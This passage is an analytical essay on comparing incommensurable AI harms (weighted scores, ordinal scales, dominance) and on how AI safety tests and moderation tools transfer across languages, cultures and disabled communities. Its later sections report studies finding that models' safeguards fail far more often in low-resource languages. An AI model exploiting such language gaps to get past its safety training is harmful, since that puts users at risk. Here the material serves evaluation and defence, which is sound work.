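The argument relies on transitivity, here the rule that anything worse than one of two equally bad things is also worse than the other. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* points out that it works only for someone who already trusts transitivity more than completeness, the rule that of any two things, either one is worse or they are equally bad. Someone who starts from completeness can reach the opposite conclusion. If neither harm is worse, they must be equally bad, and premises 2 and 3 then show that transitivity fails. Whichever rule is rejected, no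 assignment of one number to each harm can match all three premises, because ordinary numbers obey both rules.

### Vagueness, parity and ignorance

Nicolas Espinoza came to the argument from the study of risk, where a society that wants to spend its safety budget according to how bad each risk is has to know which risks are worse, and by how much. In *The Small Improvement Argument* (2008), he objected that the argument confuses incomparability with indeterminacy. Premise 3 has to mean that the claim "the larger breach is worse" is false, but our hesitation supports only the weaker conclusion that the claim isn't clearly true. Similarly, someone may hesitate to call a man with thinning hair bald without thinking it false that he is.

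Espinoza's earlier thesis on comparing risks (Royal Institute of Technology, Stockholm) added that one harm may be worse than another even if nobody can know it. Suppose that a breach is worse than the denials if it exposes 5,001 patients but not if it exposes 4,990. The two breaches are so alike that nobody could know which side of the line the larger one falls on, so an evaluator who can't see that it is worse than the denials hasn't shown that it isn't. The thesis also treats incomparability as a matter of degree, using the probability that a person prefers one option to the other. These points weaken the argument, but the mere possibility of indeterminacy doesn't refute it. Refuting it also requires a reason to think that hard comparisons really are borderline cases.

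John Broome offers such a reason in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). If we compare the same 200 denials with breaches affecting anywhere from one patient to ten million, the smallest breaches are clearly less bad than the denials and the largest are clearly worse. For some breaches in between, there is no clear answer. Broome thinks this is because "worse" is vague in the way that "bald" is. We could draw the line where breaches become worse than the denials at 3,000 patients or at 8,000, and neither would be a mistake. A comparison is definitely true only if it holds wherever we may acceptably draw the line.

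This reading explains why larger breaches in the zone seem closer to being worse than the denials. Every line that counts a breach of 4,000 as worse also counts a breach of 6,000 as worse, and some lines count only the larger one as worse. If it were simply false that each breach in the zone was worse, it would be harder to explain why larger ones seem closer.

Broome once made a more ambitious argument that relied on a "collapsing principle". Applied to harms, the principle is that if the breach is definitely not worse than the denials, but it isn't definite that the denials are not worse than the breach, then the denials are definitely worse. Broome now accepts a counterexample by Luke Elson, who wants to holiday in a large country but doesn't otherwise care about its size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is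 definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. But it also implies that China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large. Broome replies that the example is contrived and that the principle may hold in common cases, but the principle no longer provides a general proof.

Chang accepts that the two options are not equal and that neither is better, but thinks they can still be compared. As Rabinowicz explains, Chang uses the small improvement argument to rule out equality and then proposes a fourth relation, being *on a par*. Chang's example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. It uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to a hack. Mozart is comparable with the hack because he is clearly more creative. Chang thinks that one small step in creativity can't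 destroy comparability, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough grains does.

On another view, one harm is worse and we don't know which. *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability* (2018) starts from epistemicism, the theory that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. If the theory is right, the breach and the denials are comparable. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) defend complete comparability, arguing that for any comparative, such as "taller" or "worse", one of two things must have at least as much of the quality as the other.

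How risks should be ranked depends on which reading is right. If the breach and the denials are incomparable, any ranking of the two is false, and so is a tie. If the comparison is vague, a regulator may draw a line somewhere, as legislatures do when they set a voting age, but should admit that other lines were acceptable. If the harms are on a par, choosing to prevent either one is reasonable, but giving them the same score is a mistake, because one more exposed patient would then make the breach score worse, while harms on a par would still be on a par after such a small change. If we are merely ignorant, a score is an estimate and should come with a margin of error. An evaluator doesn't know a single correct exchange rate on any of these readings, so a developer can question fixed weights without deciding whether Broome or Chang is right.

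### How a false common scale works

The invented example below compares two versions of a system on severity levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Version A leaks almost nothing but discriminates severely. Version B leaks and discriminates to a moderate degree.

| | Privacy | Discrimination | Equal weights | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Equal weights, levels relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
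| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 6 |

With equal weights, A looks better. If privacy gets a weight of 0.3 and discrimination 0.7, B looks better. More generally, if w is the weight on privacy, A scores

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 5 = 5 − 4w,

and B scores

w × 4 + (1 − w) × 3 = 3 + w.

A and B are equal when w is 0.4. A wins when w is higher, and B wins when it is lower. Equal weights treat one level of privacy harm as matching one level of discrimination, which is a specific exchange rate even though it may look neutral. With the other weights, one level of discrimination matches about two and a third levels of privacy harm.

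The last column keeps equal weights and changes only the labels, from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The order is the same, so the new labels are just as valid if we know only the order, yet B now has the better average, 6 against 8.5. The result changes because averages depend on the distances between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't define. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) applies the psychologist S. S. Stevens's taxonomy to AI testing. In this taxonomy, the type of scale determines which operations make sense. Differences are meaningful on an interval scale, such as Celsius, and ratios are also meaningful on a ratio scale, such as length. Surveys can examine whether people's sense of severity rises in even steps or by multiples, which we can't tell from the numbers printed on a scale.

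Multiplying the scores doesn't help. *Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking* (2016) explains that multiplying is equivalent to adding logarithms, so, like a weighted sum, it is justified only if addition is meaningful and the weights are right. In the example, A scores 1 × 5 = 5 and B scores 4 × 3 = 12. If the top level were labelled 13 instead of 5, A would score 13 and rank worse than B.

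The same fault affects risk scores that multiply probability by severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different measures of severity produce different measures of risk. For example, a 20% chance of a level 5 harm scores 0.2 × 5 = 1, and a 50% chance of a level 3 harm scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the second risk is larger. After the relabelling, which changes 5 to 16 and 3 to 4, the scores are 3.2 and 2, so the first risk is larger.

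Better measurement would solve only part of this problem. If an evaluator replaced the levels with exact counts of exposed records and refused job applications, the distances between values on each scale would be meaningful. But somebody would still have to decide how many exposed records are as bad as one refused application.

An example from Van de Poel (2025), *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, shows both faults. An official is unsure which moral theory should govern a pandemic lockdown. The official weights utilitarianism at 0.3, a social justice theory at 0.5 and libertarianism at 0.2, and rates each policy from 0 to 60 under each theory. The weighted scores are 31 for a full lockdown and 26 each for a partial lockdown and no lockdown. The tie at 26 hides a sharp disagreement, since under libertarianism no lockdown is rated 60 and a partial one 5. When the ratings are unavailable,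 some philosophers use only the order of the policies under each theory, giving three points for first place, two for second and one for third. With the same weights, a partial lockdown then wins with 2.3 points, against 2.0 for a full one.

### What survives without weights

Some comparisons come out the same under any choice of weights and labels. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every harm and better on at least one. A third version, C, might have level 4 for privacy and level 5 for discrimination. Version A is as good as C on discrimination and better on privacy, while version B is as good as C on privacy and better on discrimination. Both dominate C, so C is worse than either whatever the weights, and a developer can discard it.

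The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. A and B both rank above C but are not ranked against each other. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) uses a partial order to report how optimisation algorithms perform on several criteria, although most benchmarks in that field force a complete ranking. A safety report could rank harms in the same way.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a real use of this approach. A research group used national registry records to simulate hundreds of policies for allocating donor livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances gives sicker patients a better chance wherever they live, but it lengthens transport and puts the organs at risk. The group recorded deaths, transport distance and regional differences in access, among other outcomes. It then plotted the policies that no other policy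 dominated and left the choice among them to policymakers.

Dominance becomes less useful as the list of harms grows. If harms were independent and scores never tied, one option would dominate in half of random pairs with two harms, but in only about one in 2,000 pairs with AILuminate's twelve. Real harms tend to go together, so dominance is more common than this calculation suggests. Checking for dominance also doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. In Wang's example, the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake is easy, but neither option dominates because each provides something the other lacks.

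Ranking systems by a majority vote among the harms can produce a cycle. Suppose three systems rank P, Q, R from best to worst on privacy, Q, R, P on discrimination and R, P, Q on injuries. Then P beats Q on two of the three harms, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cases in which the rankings are similar enough to avoid the problem. It tested sets of language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One condition for a well-behaved overall ranking held in 99.98% of cases with three measures of accuracy, but in 39.79% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, such as time. Harms as different as leaks and injuries are probably more like the second set of measures than the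 first, though the percentages may not carry over.

Thresholds don't need weights either. A rule that no harm may exceed level 4 excludes A and C and leaves B, and relabelling the levels wouldn't change that as long as their order stayed the same. The choice of level 4 does need a reason, which can differ from harm to harm. Van de Poel lists several principles from the literature on acceptable risk, including whether people gave fully informed consent and whether the damage can be reversed, repaired or compensated. The drawback of a threshold is its abrupt cutoff. A fails at level 5 however well it protects privacy, much as if severe discrimination took priority over everything else. Some statutes set such limits for deaths, money and rights, so the same problem arises in law.

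An evaluator who can't defend exact weights may still be able to defend a range of them. Suppose reasonable people put the weight on privacy between 0.45 and 0.6, and the original levels are evenly spaced. A beats B throughout that range. If the reasonable range is 0.3 to 0.5, which version is better depends on the weight chosen. That remains true after a small improvement in B's discrimination score, from 3 to 2.9, because the break-even weight rises only from 0.40 to 0.41, still inside the range. A formula with the weight fixed at 0.4 would have rated the two versions equal before the improvement and B better after it.

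Wang proposes building this into AI agents by giving each agent several reward models with slightly different weights. The agent would act when all the models agreed and treat the choice as hard when they didn't. Wang hasn't tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one model, but a safety evaluator needs only a spreadsheet to compare published scores under several sets of weights.

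An evaluator must still choose among the options that survive. The economist Amartya Sen suggested that an option is rational to choose if no available option is better, which permits both A and B. The philosopher Isaac Levi's stricter rule permits only options that are best in at least one respect. Levi's rule looks too strict for harms. It would exclude a compromise version D, with level 2 for privacy and level 4 for discrimination, because D is best on neither. Yet D has the lowest weighted score of any version when the weight on privacy is between a third and a half, and many people would choose it.

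### Commensuration as something people do

In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens define commensuration as comparing different things by a common metric, and treat it as work that people do and as a form of power. They also ask what is at stake, politically as well as intellectually, when someone calls a thing incommensurable. That question matters for AI too, because a community may call a harm incommensurable to stop a company from paying to escape responsibility for it, while a company could use the same word to argue that no regulator may set a limit.

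Raz observes that many people would be insulted by an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks refusing to treat companionship and money as exchangeable is part of having such a relationship. He doesn't think the refusal shows that companionship is worth more than any sum, since that would make everyone who works away from home irrational. Chang objects that this account makes incommensurability depend on whether a person takes part in a convention such as marriage. This dependence may be an advantage for harm evaluation, because it gives evaluators a reason to ask the affected people which exchanges they reject.

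Publishing a score also changes what people do, an effect known as reactivity. Espeland and Michael Sauder have studied it in rankings and discuss it in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021). AILuminate's pooled grade, for example, may lead developers to fix the easiest violations before the most dangerous ones.

Evaluators can also impose a common measure through the questions they ask. AI developers often show people two options and make them pick one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between incomparable options can look irrational. The person may pick at random and so reverse their choice when asked the same question again, and a model that learns from the answers will treat the reversal as an error.

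In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person whose priorities may conflict. Their main example is a runaway trolley that will hit either 1,000 strangers or the person's mother, so that saving the most people conflicts with protecting family. In simulations, they measured how much worse a learning system performed when such a person had to answer despite being undecided, for example by picking at random or always following one priority. The losses were large on some measures and modest on others. When people could instead report that they were undecided, the system needed considerably fewer questions to learn their preferences accurately. A survey on which of two AI harms is worse could offer the same option with almost no extra effort.

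Flanigan and Si also show that some priorities apply to the whole pattern of decisions and can't be assessed one case at a time. An example is the requirement that harm should not fall disproportionately on protected groups. Whether one more wrongful refusal violates it depends on who received the other refusals. Forced choices between single cases may not reveal such a priority at all. A grade that adds up harmful answers one by one has a similar defect, because it counts 60 insults spread over many groups the same as 60 aimed at one.

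### "We have to choose anyway"

The strongest objection to all this is that people trade harms off even when they refuse to weigh them. The hospital will buy one assistant or the other, and its choice will favour either the patients who would be injured or those who would be exposed. If every decision implies an exchange rate between harms, it is better to publish the rate than to hide it. Wang describes how self-driving cars choose a path by minimising a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other terms. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives well in tests, and nobody claims the result is a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk. *Actually, It's About Ethics in Computational Social Science* (2015) makes a related case for a common framework in research ethics. The framework's assumptions are simple, but it gives researchers a way to compare risks and benefits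 when they might otherwise say only "well, it depends".

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that human values have no correct weights. But listing the undominated options only postpones the problem, because a system that acts has to pick one. It can use an implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human each time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions.

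The objection is right that someone must choose and that hidden weights are worse than open ones, but wrong that every choice reveals an exchange rate. If the developer in the example releases B, an observer can infer at most that the weight on privacy was below 0.4, and only if the developer used weights at all. Wang points out that a person who picks one of two options may have preferred it, picked arbitrarily, or formed a preference only while deliberating. *Ethics2vec* (2025) proposes inferring an automated system's hidden trade-offs from its behaviour. That should work better for a car that minimises a weighted sum than for a committee whose reasons change from case to case.

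One advantage of fixed weights is that they keep choices consistent over time. Suppose a company may choose either option when two are incomparable. It replaces version A with B, and a year later replaces B with C, which is incomparable to B but slightly worse than A. Each step was permissible, but the company ended up with a worse version than it started with. Fixed weights prevent this as long as the weights and scores mean the same thing each year. A company without fixed weights can avoid it by keeping a record of earlier versions and rejecting any new version that an earlier, still available one dominates.

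Even if harms are commensurable, we still need to know the exchange rate between them to choose between options. A commenter on McCay's *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a 2025 post arguing that incommensurable values are an obstacle to AI safety, objected that every action carries some chance of trading off such values, so we could never act. The commenter added that if there is any chance that the values are commensurable, only that possibility gives us a reason to act, and we should follow it. But when the plausible rates lie on both sides of the break-even point, assuming commensurability doesn't by itself favour A or B. An evaluator could average over the rates, but would then need a probability for each, and those are as hard to defend as the weights.

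*Incomparability Implies Nihilism*, a blog post, takes the worry further. Even a drive to the store can change which people are later born. If the lives of different people are incomparable, hardly any action, including releasing a chatbot, is better or worse than another. The reply depends on a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Imagine two systems, each with an even chance of causing the data breach or the housing denials from the earlier example. Whenever one would cause the breach, the other would cause the denials. Each harm is slightly milder when the first system causes it. Hare would choose the first system because it offers a milder version of the same gamble. Other philosophers disagree because the first system's outcome isn't better than the second's in either case. If Hare is right, we can ignore unpredictable side effects that are equally likely on both sides and still let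 the foreseeable harms guide the decision.

Van de Poel also argues against basing a decision on a single number because a government owes a justification to the people on whom it imposes a risk. A total of 31 against 26 doesn't provide one. The developer of versions A and B could publish the separate scores, the break-even weight of 0.4 and its reasons for giving privacy less weight than that, so that someone whose records leaked could dispute those reasons.

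## Experiments on safety tests across languages, cultures and communities

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts an early test of whether harm predictions transfer between languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in 2023 that a widely used model's safeguards failed on under 1% of unsafe requests in English but on 79% in languages with little training data. A developer who had tested only in English would have expected almost no failures in those languages.

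Such a gap may arise because the translation changed the request, because the model reads or writes the language badly, or because speakers of the language have a different idea of what counts as harm. An evaluator can redo a bad translation, and a developer can train the model on more Swahili text. But if Thai and American readers disagree about whether an answer is harmful, neither remedy helps, and somebody has to decide whose judgement the test should follow.

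### Bad translation

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes. They tested 61 configurations, each a GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek model at one setting of randomness, on 315 supposedly harmful requests in ten languages. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses as safe or unsafe, and its grades matched those of human raters on at least 93% of a sample of 300.

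The analysis uses item response theory, with which examiners estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of marks. Here the models are the pupils and the requests are the questions:

P(safe) = σ( α_i × [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The term θ_j is the general robustness of model j, and δ_jL is how far that robustness differs in language L. The term β_i is how hard request i is to handle safely in English, γ_L is the extra difficulty of language L across all requests, and τ_iL is the extra difficulty specific to request i in language L. The factor α_i measures how sharply request i separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ_jL, γ_L and τ_iL are all zero.

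As an invented example, suppose α is 1, a model's robustness is 3 and a request's difficulty is 1. The model responds safely in English with probability σ(2), or 88%. If every request is 0.5 harder in Swahili, the probability falls to 82%. If this request is harder in Swahili by a further 1.5, the probability falls to 50%. A plain failure rate would combine the two effects, although a developer would treat a general weakness in Swahili differently from a problem with one request.

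Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable faults. The average τ was 0.58 for the poor translations and 0.13 for the good ones, so bad translation affects τ, but it was too rare to account for most of the gaps. Six of the fifty largest gaps came from severe mistranslations, such as a request about hot-wiring a car that became one about warming it up. Zhang and colleagues treat these mistranslations as faults in the dataset.

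Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok and all four DeepSeek configurations. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, whereas GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations also failed most often in English. An English test would therefore overestimate Grok's failures in Bengali and underestimate those of many GPT models in Javanese, so evaluators can't correct English results by applying the same factor to every model in a given language.

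Zhang and colleagues also ran a nearly direct test of transfer. They hid all the results for one language and used the rest to predict which responses in that language would be safe. Given one safe and one unsafe response, their predictive model assigned the safe one the higher probability 87.5% of the time. Guesses based on a language's past failure rate did no better than chance, because the hidden language had no past rate to use. This is good evidence that the requests and models that lead to unsafe responses in nine languages tend to do so in a tenth. However, the test only measured how well the predictive model ranked responses, and it could rank them correctly while getting the overall failure rate wrong.

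The request-specific gaps are also less reliable than the predictions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with another language as the baseline, the lists of the hundred largest gaps had an overlap equivalent to about 55 shared entries. That is far more than chance would produce, but a developer using such a list to choose what to fix would make rather different choices depending on the baseline.

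### Weak ability in a language

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside the models. Earlier research had found that when a model refuses a request, its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, shift in a characteristic direction. Oppong and colleagues estimated this direction in English by subtracting the average activations for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones. They did the same subtraction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and calculated how much of the English shift reappeared:

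retained share = (r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100%

The retained share is 100% for an identical shift, 0% for a shift at right angles, and negative for a shift in the opposite direction. With literal translations, it was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of four languages and three models (Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5). The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. In six combinations, the share was negative.

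The experiment also helps to separate the effects of language and culture. Native speakers prepared each harmful prompt in two versions, one a corrected literal translation and the other reworded to suit local life. Both versions shifted the activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means identical. In these models, changing the language mattered far more than changing the cultural setting. Native speakers who read the outputs found Twi answers that copied the prompt or switched to Bible verses, and Amharic answers that turned into garbled script. They also found a fluent Swahili answer from Mistral that complied with a harmful request, so that model had understood the request and still hadn't refused.

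The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers hadn't explicitly trained any of them for safety in African languages. Amharic text also breaks into many small fragments before a model processes it, which alone may distort the activations. Because Oppong and colleagues observed the activations without altering them, they can't show that the missing shift caused the missing refusals. Their study gives good reason to doubt that English safety training carries over to African languages in small models, but it is weak evidence about the largest models.

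A model can also look safe because it lacks ability. If it cannot understand a harmful request, it can't do much to help, and most tests would count its muddled reply as harmless. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested ten models in seven languages and sorted a sample of the harmless replies. When four small models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% of these replies were real refusals, while 51.5% cited the language as the problem or were unusable. In Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9% were real refusals. For four commercial models, refusals made up 77% to 91% of the harmless replies, depending on the language. An automated judge sorted the replies and nobody checked the results by hand, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

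The small models' low harm rate in Igbo is a poor basis for predicting how safe their successors will be. A later version that understood Igbo better might give more harmful answers even if its safety training hadn't changed. Incomprehension doesn't explain Grok's better record outside English, though, since Zhang and colleagues found it in only 2.2% of the cases they checked in that family.

Software meant to catch harmful text is also weaker in some languages. Sabadin and colleagues ran five openly available moderation systems on public test suites in eleven languages. The hateful examples contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, while the harmless examples, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it, resembled hate on the surface. A system that judges text by its vocabulary will probably confuse the two.

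The standard was the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same examples. Here are the scores for five of the eleven languages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Language | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Small Qwen3Guard | Larger Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
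| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The three right-hand systems are guard models. In 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language, the system did reliably worse than native speakers. The test suite's makers had kept only those English examples that most annotators agreed on, but the systems still did reliably worse in 46 of the 50 pairs without English. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless examples as hateful. The guard models matched the French annotators because the examples were contentious, and probably not because the models understood French especially well.

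Larger models improved scores much more in some languages than in others. The small Qwen3Guard scored 0.65 on average across nine languages, and the larger one scored 0.81. Scores hardly changed in Arabic and romanised Hindi, though native speakers had little trouble with either. The larger model missed between 9% and 24% of the hateful examples in the nine other languages, but 63% in Arabic and 77% in romanised Hindi. A buyer who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the larger model was much better in every language.

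Looking at only one kind of error is just as misleading. The keyword list flagged none of the Hindi examples, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script and the test used Latin letters, as many people do online. If we counted only the harmless examples it flagged, it would seem to treat Hindi speakers perfectly.

Some gap between the best and worst language will appear even if a system serves all of them equally well. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that with ten languages, 100 examples in each and a true error rate of 10% everywhere, chance alone produces an average gap of 9.2 percentage points. They compared the gaps they measured with baselines of this kind. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate was 54.9 points even without Hindi, against about 20 expected by chance. The gap in false alarms was 11.2 points, against 11.6 expected. So for this system,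 predictions about false alarms would have transferred between languages fairly well, but those about missed hate would have failed badly.

Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises it. The paper recommends judging a message by what it does instead of the words it contains. Tuteliq works on this approach, but the paper doesn't test it. The shortfalls were measured with public data and open models, so others can check them. A more serious limitation is that the guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots but were tested here on hate speech. Selbst and colleagues' portability trap may account for some of the shortfall, though it wouldn't explain why the results were so much worse in Arabic than in Spanish.

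### A different idea of harm

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) varies language and culture separately. It has 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. For one part, people fluent in both languages corrected machine translations of items from existing English benchmarks. For another, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts about 1,338 local topics, such as festivals and public figures. A third part covers things that people in each country think one should not do, and includes requests for content that encourages them or presents them as acceptable.

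Every item also exists in English, so the benchmark can separate a guard model's trouble with a language, such as Thai, from its trouble with a local culture, such as Thailand's. Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 models and scored them out of 100 on how well they caught harmful items without flagging safe ones. In each part of the benchmark, scores were on average 5 to 6 points lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English. On prompts, scores were about 36 points lower for local taboos than for general items, even when both were in English.

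GPT-4o, a general model that the group also used as a guard, scored 98.9 in English and 98.1 in the regional languages on prompts about local topics. On prompts about taboos, it scored 65.2 and 59.7. It handled local names and places well when the intention was obvious, but did badly when it had to know that something was offensive in a particular country.

The drop of 36 points probably exaggerates the effect of culture. On this measure, random guessing scores the percentage of items that are harmful, so a set with fewer harmful items produces lower scores. The part on taboos contains many ambiguous prompts, which the scoring counts as safe. For responses, where ambiguous cases count as harmful, the drop was 21 points. Tasawong and colleagues also kept only prompts that the model writing the sample answers had not refused, which biases the set towards harms that models overlook. Neither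 problem affects the comparison between languages, because the items are the same in each.

The annotators disagreed more about cultural topics than about general ones. For example, Thai annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. Insulting the monarchy is a crime in Thailand, but Tasawong and colleagues note that criticising it is legal. Items on which the four annotators reached no clear majority were labelled "sensitive". Three guard models examined more closely almost always rated these items as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

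Telling a model to consider local norms did little unless its training data already covered them. The instruction raised the score of SEA-LION, a model trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points on prompts in regional languages. It slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. An apparent difference in ideas of harm may therefore partly reflect gaps in training data, which developers can fill.

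However, knowledge won't settle what the right answer is. The annotation guidelines for the taboo items required content to be culturally appropriate in terms of a country's "tradition and regulation". Under that rule, a guard model might be correct to block a dissident's pamphlet, which a human rights group would call a harm. The Thai annotators disagreed with each other even though they were from the same country, which shows that country is also too coarse a category for deciding whose idea of harm to use.

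The data of Zhang and colleagues also show some effect of cultural differences. Native speakers looked at 30 requests with perfect translations but very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to American institutions or slurs that mean little elsewhere, and five had become less menacing or less precise, or had changed in tone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that 12 requests are too few to explain the gaps in general.

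A translated benchmark can also miss harms altogether, because it contains only those its original writers thought of. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that translated English benchmarks don't adequately represent harms rooted in local culture. One study they cite found that a model told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. An American test writer would be unlikely to ask about those products. Everyone would agree that poisoning is a harm, so this failure comes from local circumstances, not from differences in values. Benchmarks for African languages are particularly scarce, according to the review.

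### A test built with disabled people

Communities can differ within a single language. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) presents a taxonomy, developed at Microsoft, of harms to disabled people. More than 100 people with disabilities took part in five workshops, and disabled contributors could in effect veto any category they didn't recognise as a harm. Some of the twelve categories, such as physical harm, appear in most taxonomies. Less familiar ones include pity, erasure (ignoring a disability where it is relevant) and digital strain (answers so long or badly organised that they overload people who process information differently).

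The test has 175 English prompts, of which 94 are meant to provoke a bad answer and 81 are ordinary questions. In one prompt, a user asks how a blind person can cook an egg, and it would be dangerous for the model to recommend touching the hot pan. In another, someone who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong. A complete list would answer the question but make the person more anxious.

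Kim and colleagues gave the prompts to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 and obtained 525 responses. Two annotators labelled each response as harmful or safe. They came from a group of four who between them had experience of mobility impairments, neurodiversity, mental illness and low vision. The two annotators disagreed on 143 responses (27.2%). A fifth person judged 57 of these harmful and 86 safe, which gave an overall harm rate of 23.6%.

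That figure depends heavily on the fifth person. The annotators agreed that about 67 responses were harmful. The overall rate would be 12.8% if every disputed response were counted as safe and 40.0% if all of them were counted as harmful. The fifth person had experience of testing AI systems but not of disability. Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer of the subtle harms than annotators with relevant experience, so a different adjudicator could have produced a noticeably higher rate.

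Harm also varied by type of disability. After adjudication, the rate of harmful responses was 37.3% for prompts about vision, 30.0% for hearing and speech, and 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning. Applying the overall rate of about 24% to blind users would therefore underestimate the harm found in the test. Type of disability looks like an effect modifier, but the prompts for each type were mostly different, so we can't be sure whether the models treated blind people worse or the questions about blindness were harder. The gap persisted within each model and in nine of the ten categories that could be compared, so it is unlikely that a few difficult prompts produced it.

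The annotators, who had quite different disabilities, also rated how harmful each prompt was, from 1 to 5. Their ratings put the twelve categories, which included pity, physical danger and loss of rights, in nearly the same order. The rank correlation was 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. With twelve categories, one or two swaps between neighbours would give about the same figure. This counts against strong relativism, the view that each community has its own idea of harm and that no ranking can be shared.

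The evidence is still narrow. There were only four annotators, all working in English, and three of them were the paper's authors, who were applying a taxonomy they had helped to write. None of the four had direct experience of deafness. Kim and colleagues also report that each annotator's highest-rated categories matched their own disability. This is hard to reconcile with the annotators ranking the categories in almost the same order, unless the differences were very small. Surveys would be needed to show whether the wider public agrees as closely.

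The annotators agreed on how to rank the categories but not on how high to rate them. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, so a rule that flagged anything rated 3 or above would flag a typical prompt using one annotator's ratings and pass it using another's. An evaluator could still use the ratings to decide which categories to fix first.

Kim and colleagues had annotators rate the severity of each prompt as mild, moderate or severe on how quickly someone would need to respond, on its legal consequences and on the harm to the person. The paper keeps the three ratings separate because they can differ. Dangerous physical advice may break no law, and an argument for denying blind people the vote puts nobody in immediate physical danger. Agreement on these ratings was only moderate. The overall harm rate drops the distinction, however. It counts a pitying answer and a dangerous one once each,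 so it weights different harms equally, as AILuminate's top-level grade does.

Agreement about the responses was high on physical harm and stereotyping but barely above chance on pity. The annotators used the same instructions throughout, which suggests that disabled people really do differ over pity and that vague guidelines weren't the main problem. Kim and colleagues suggest separating outputs that no system should produce from those that depend on a community's preferences. Some words would fall into the second group. "Handicapped", for example, is an official term in French but offensive in English, so a translated list of banned words would be wrong in one of the two languages.

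Kim and colleagues ran two standard safety tools on the responses. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 1% of those the annotators had labelled harmful, and a hate-speech classifier caught 2%. Both tools mainly detect hostility, so they can miss harmful answers that are polite, such as one that patronises a deaf jobseeker.

### Models as judges

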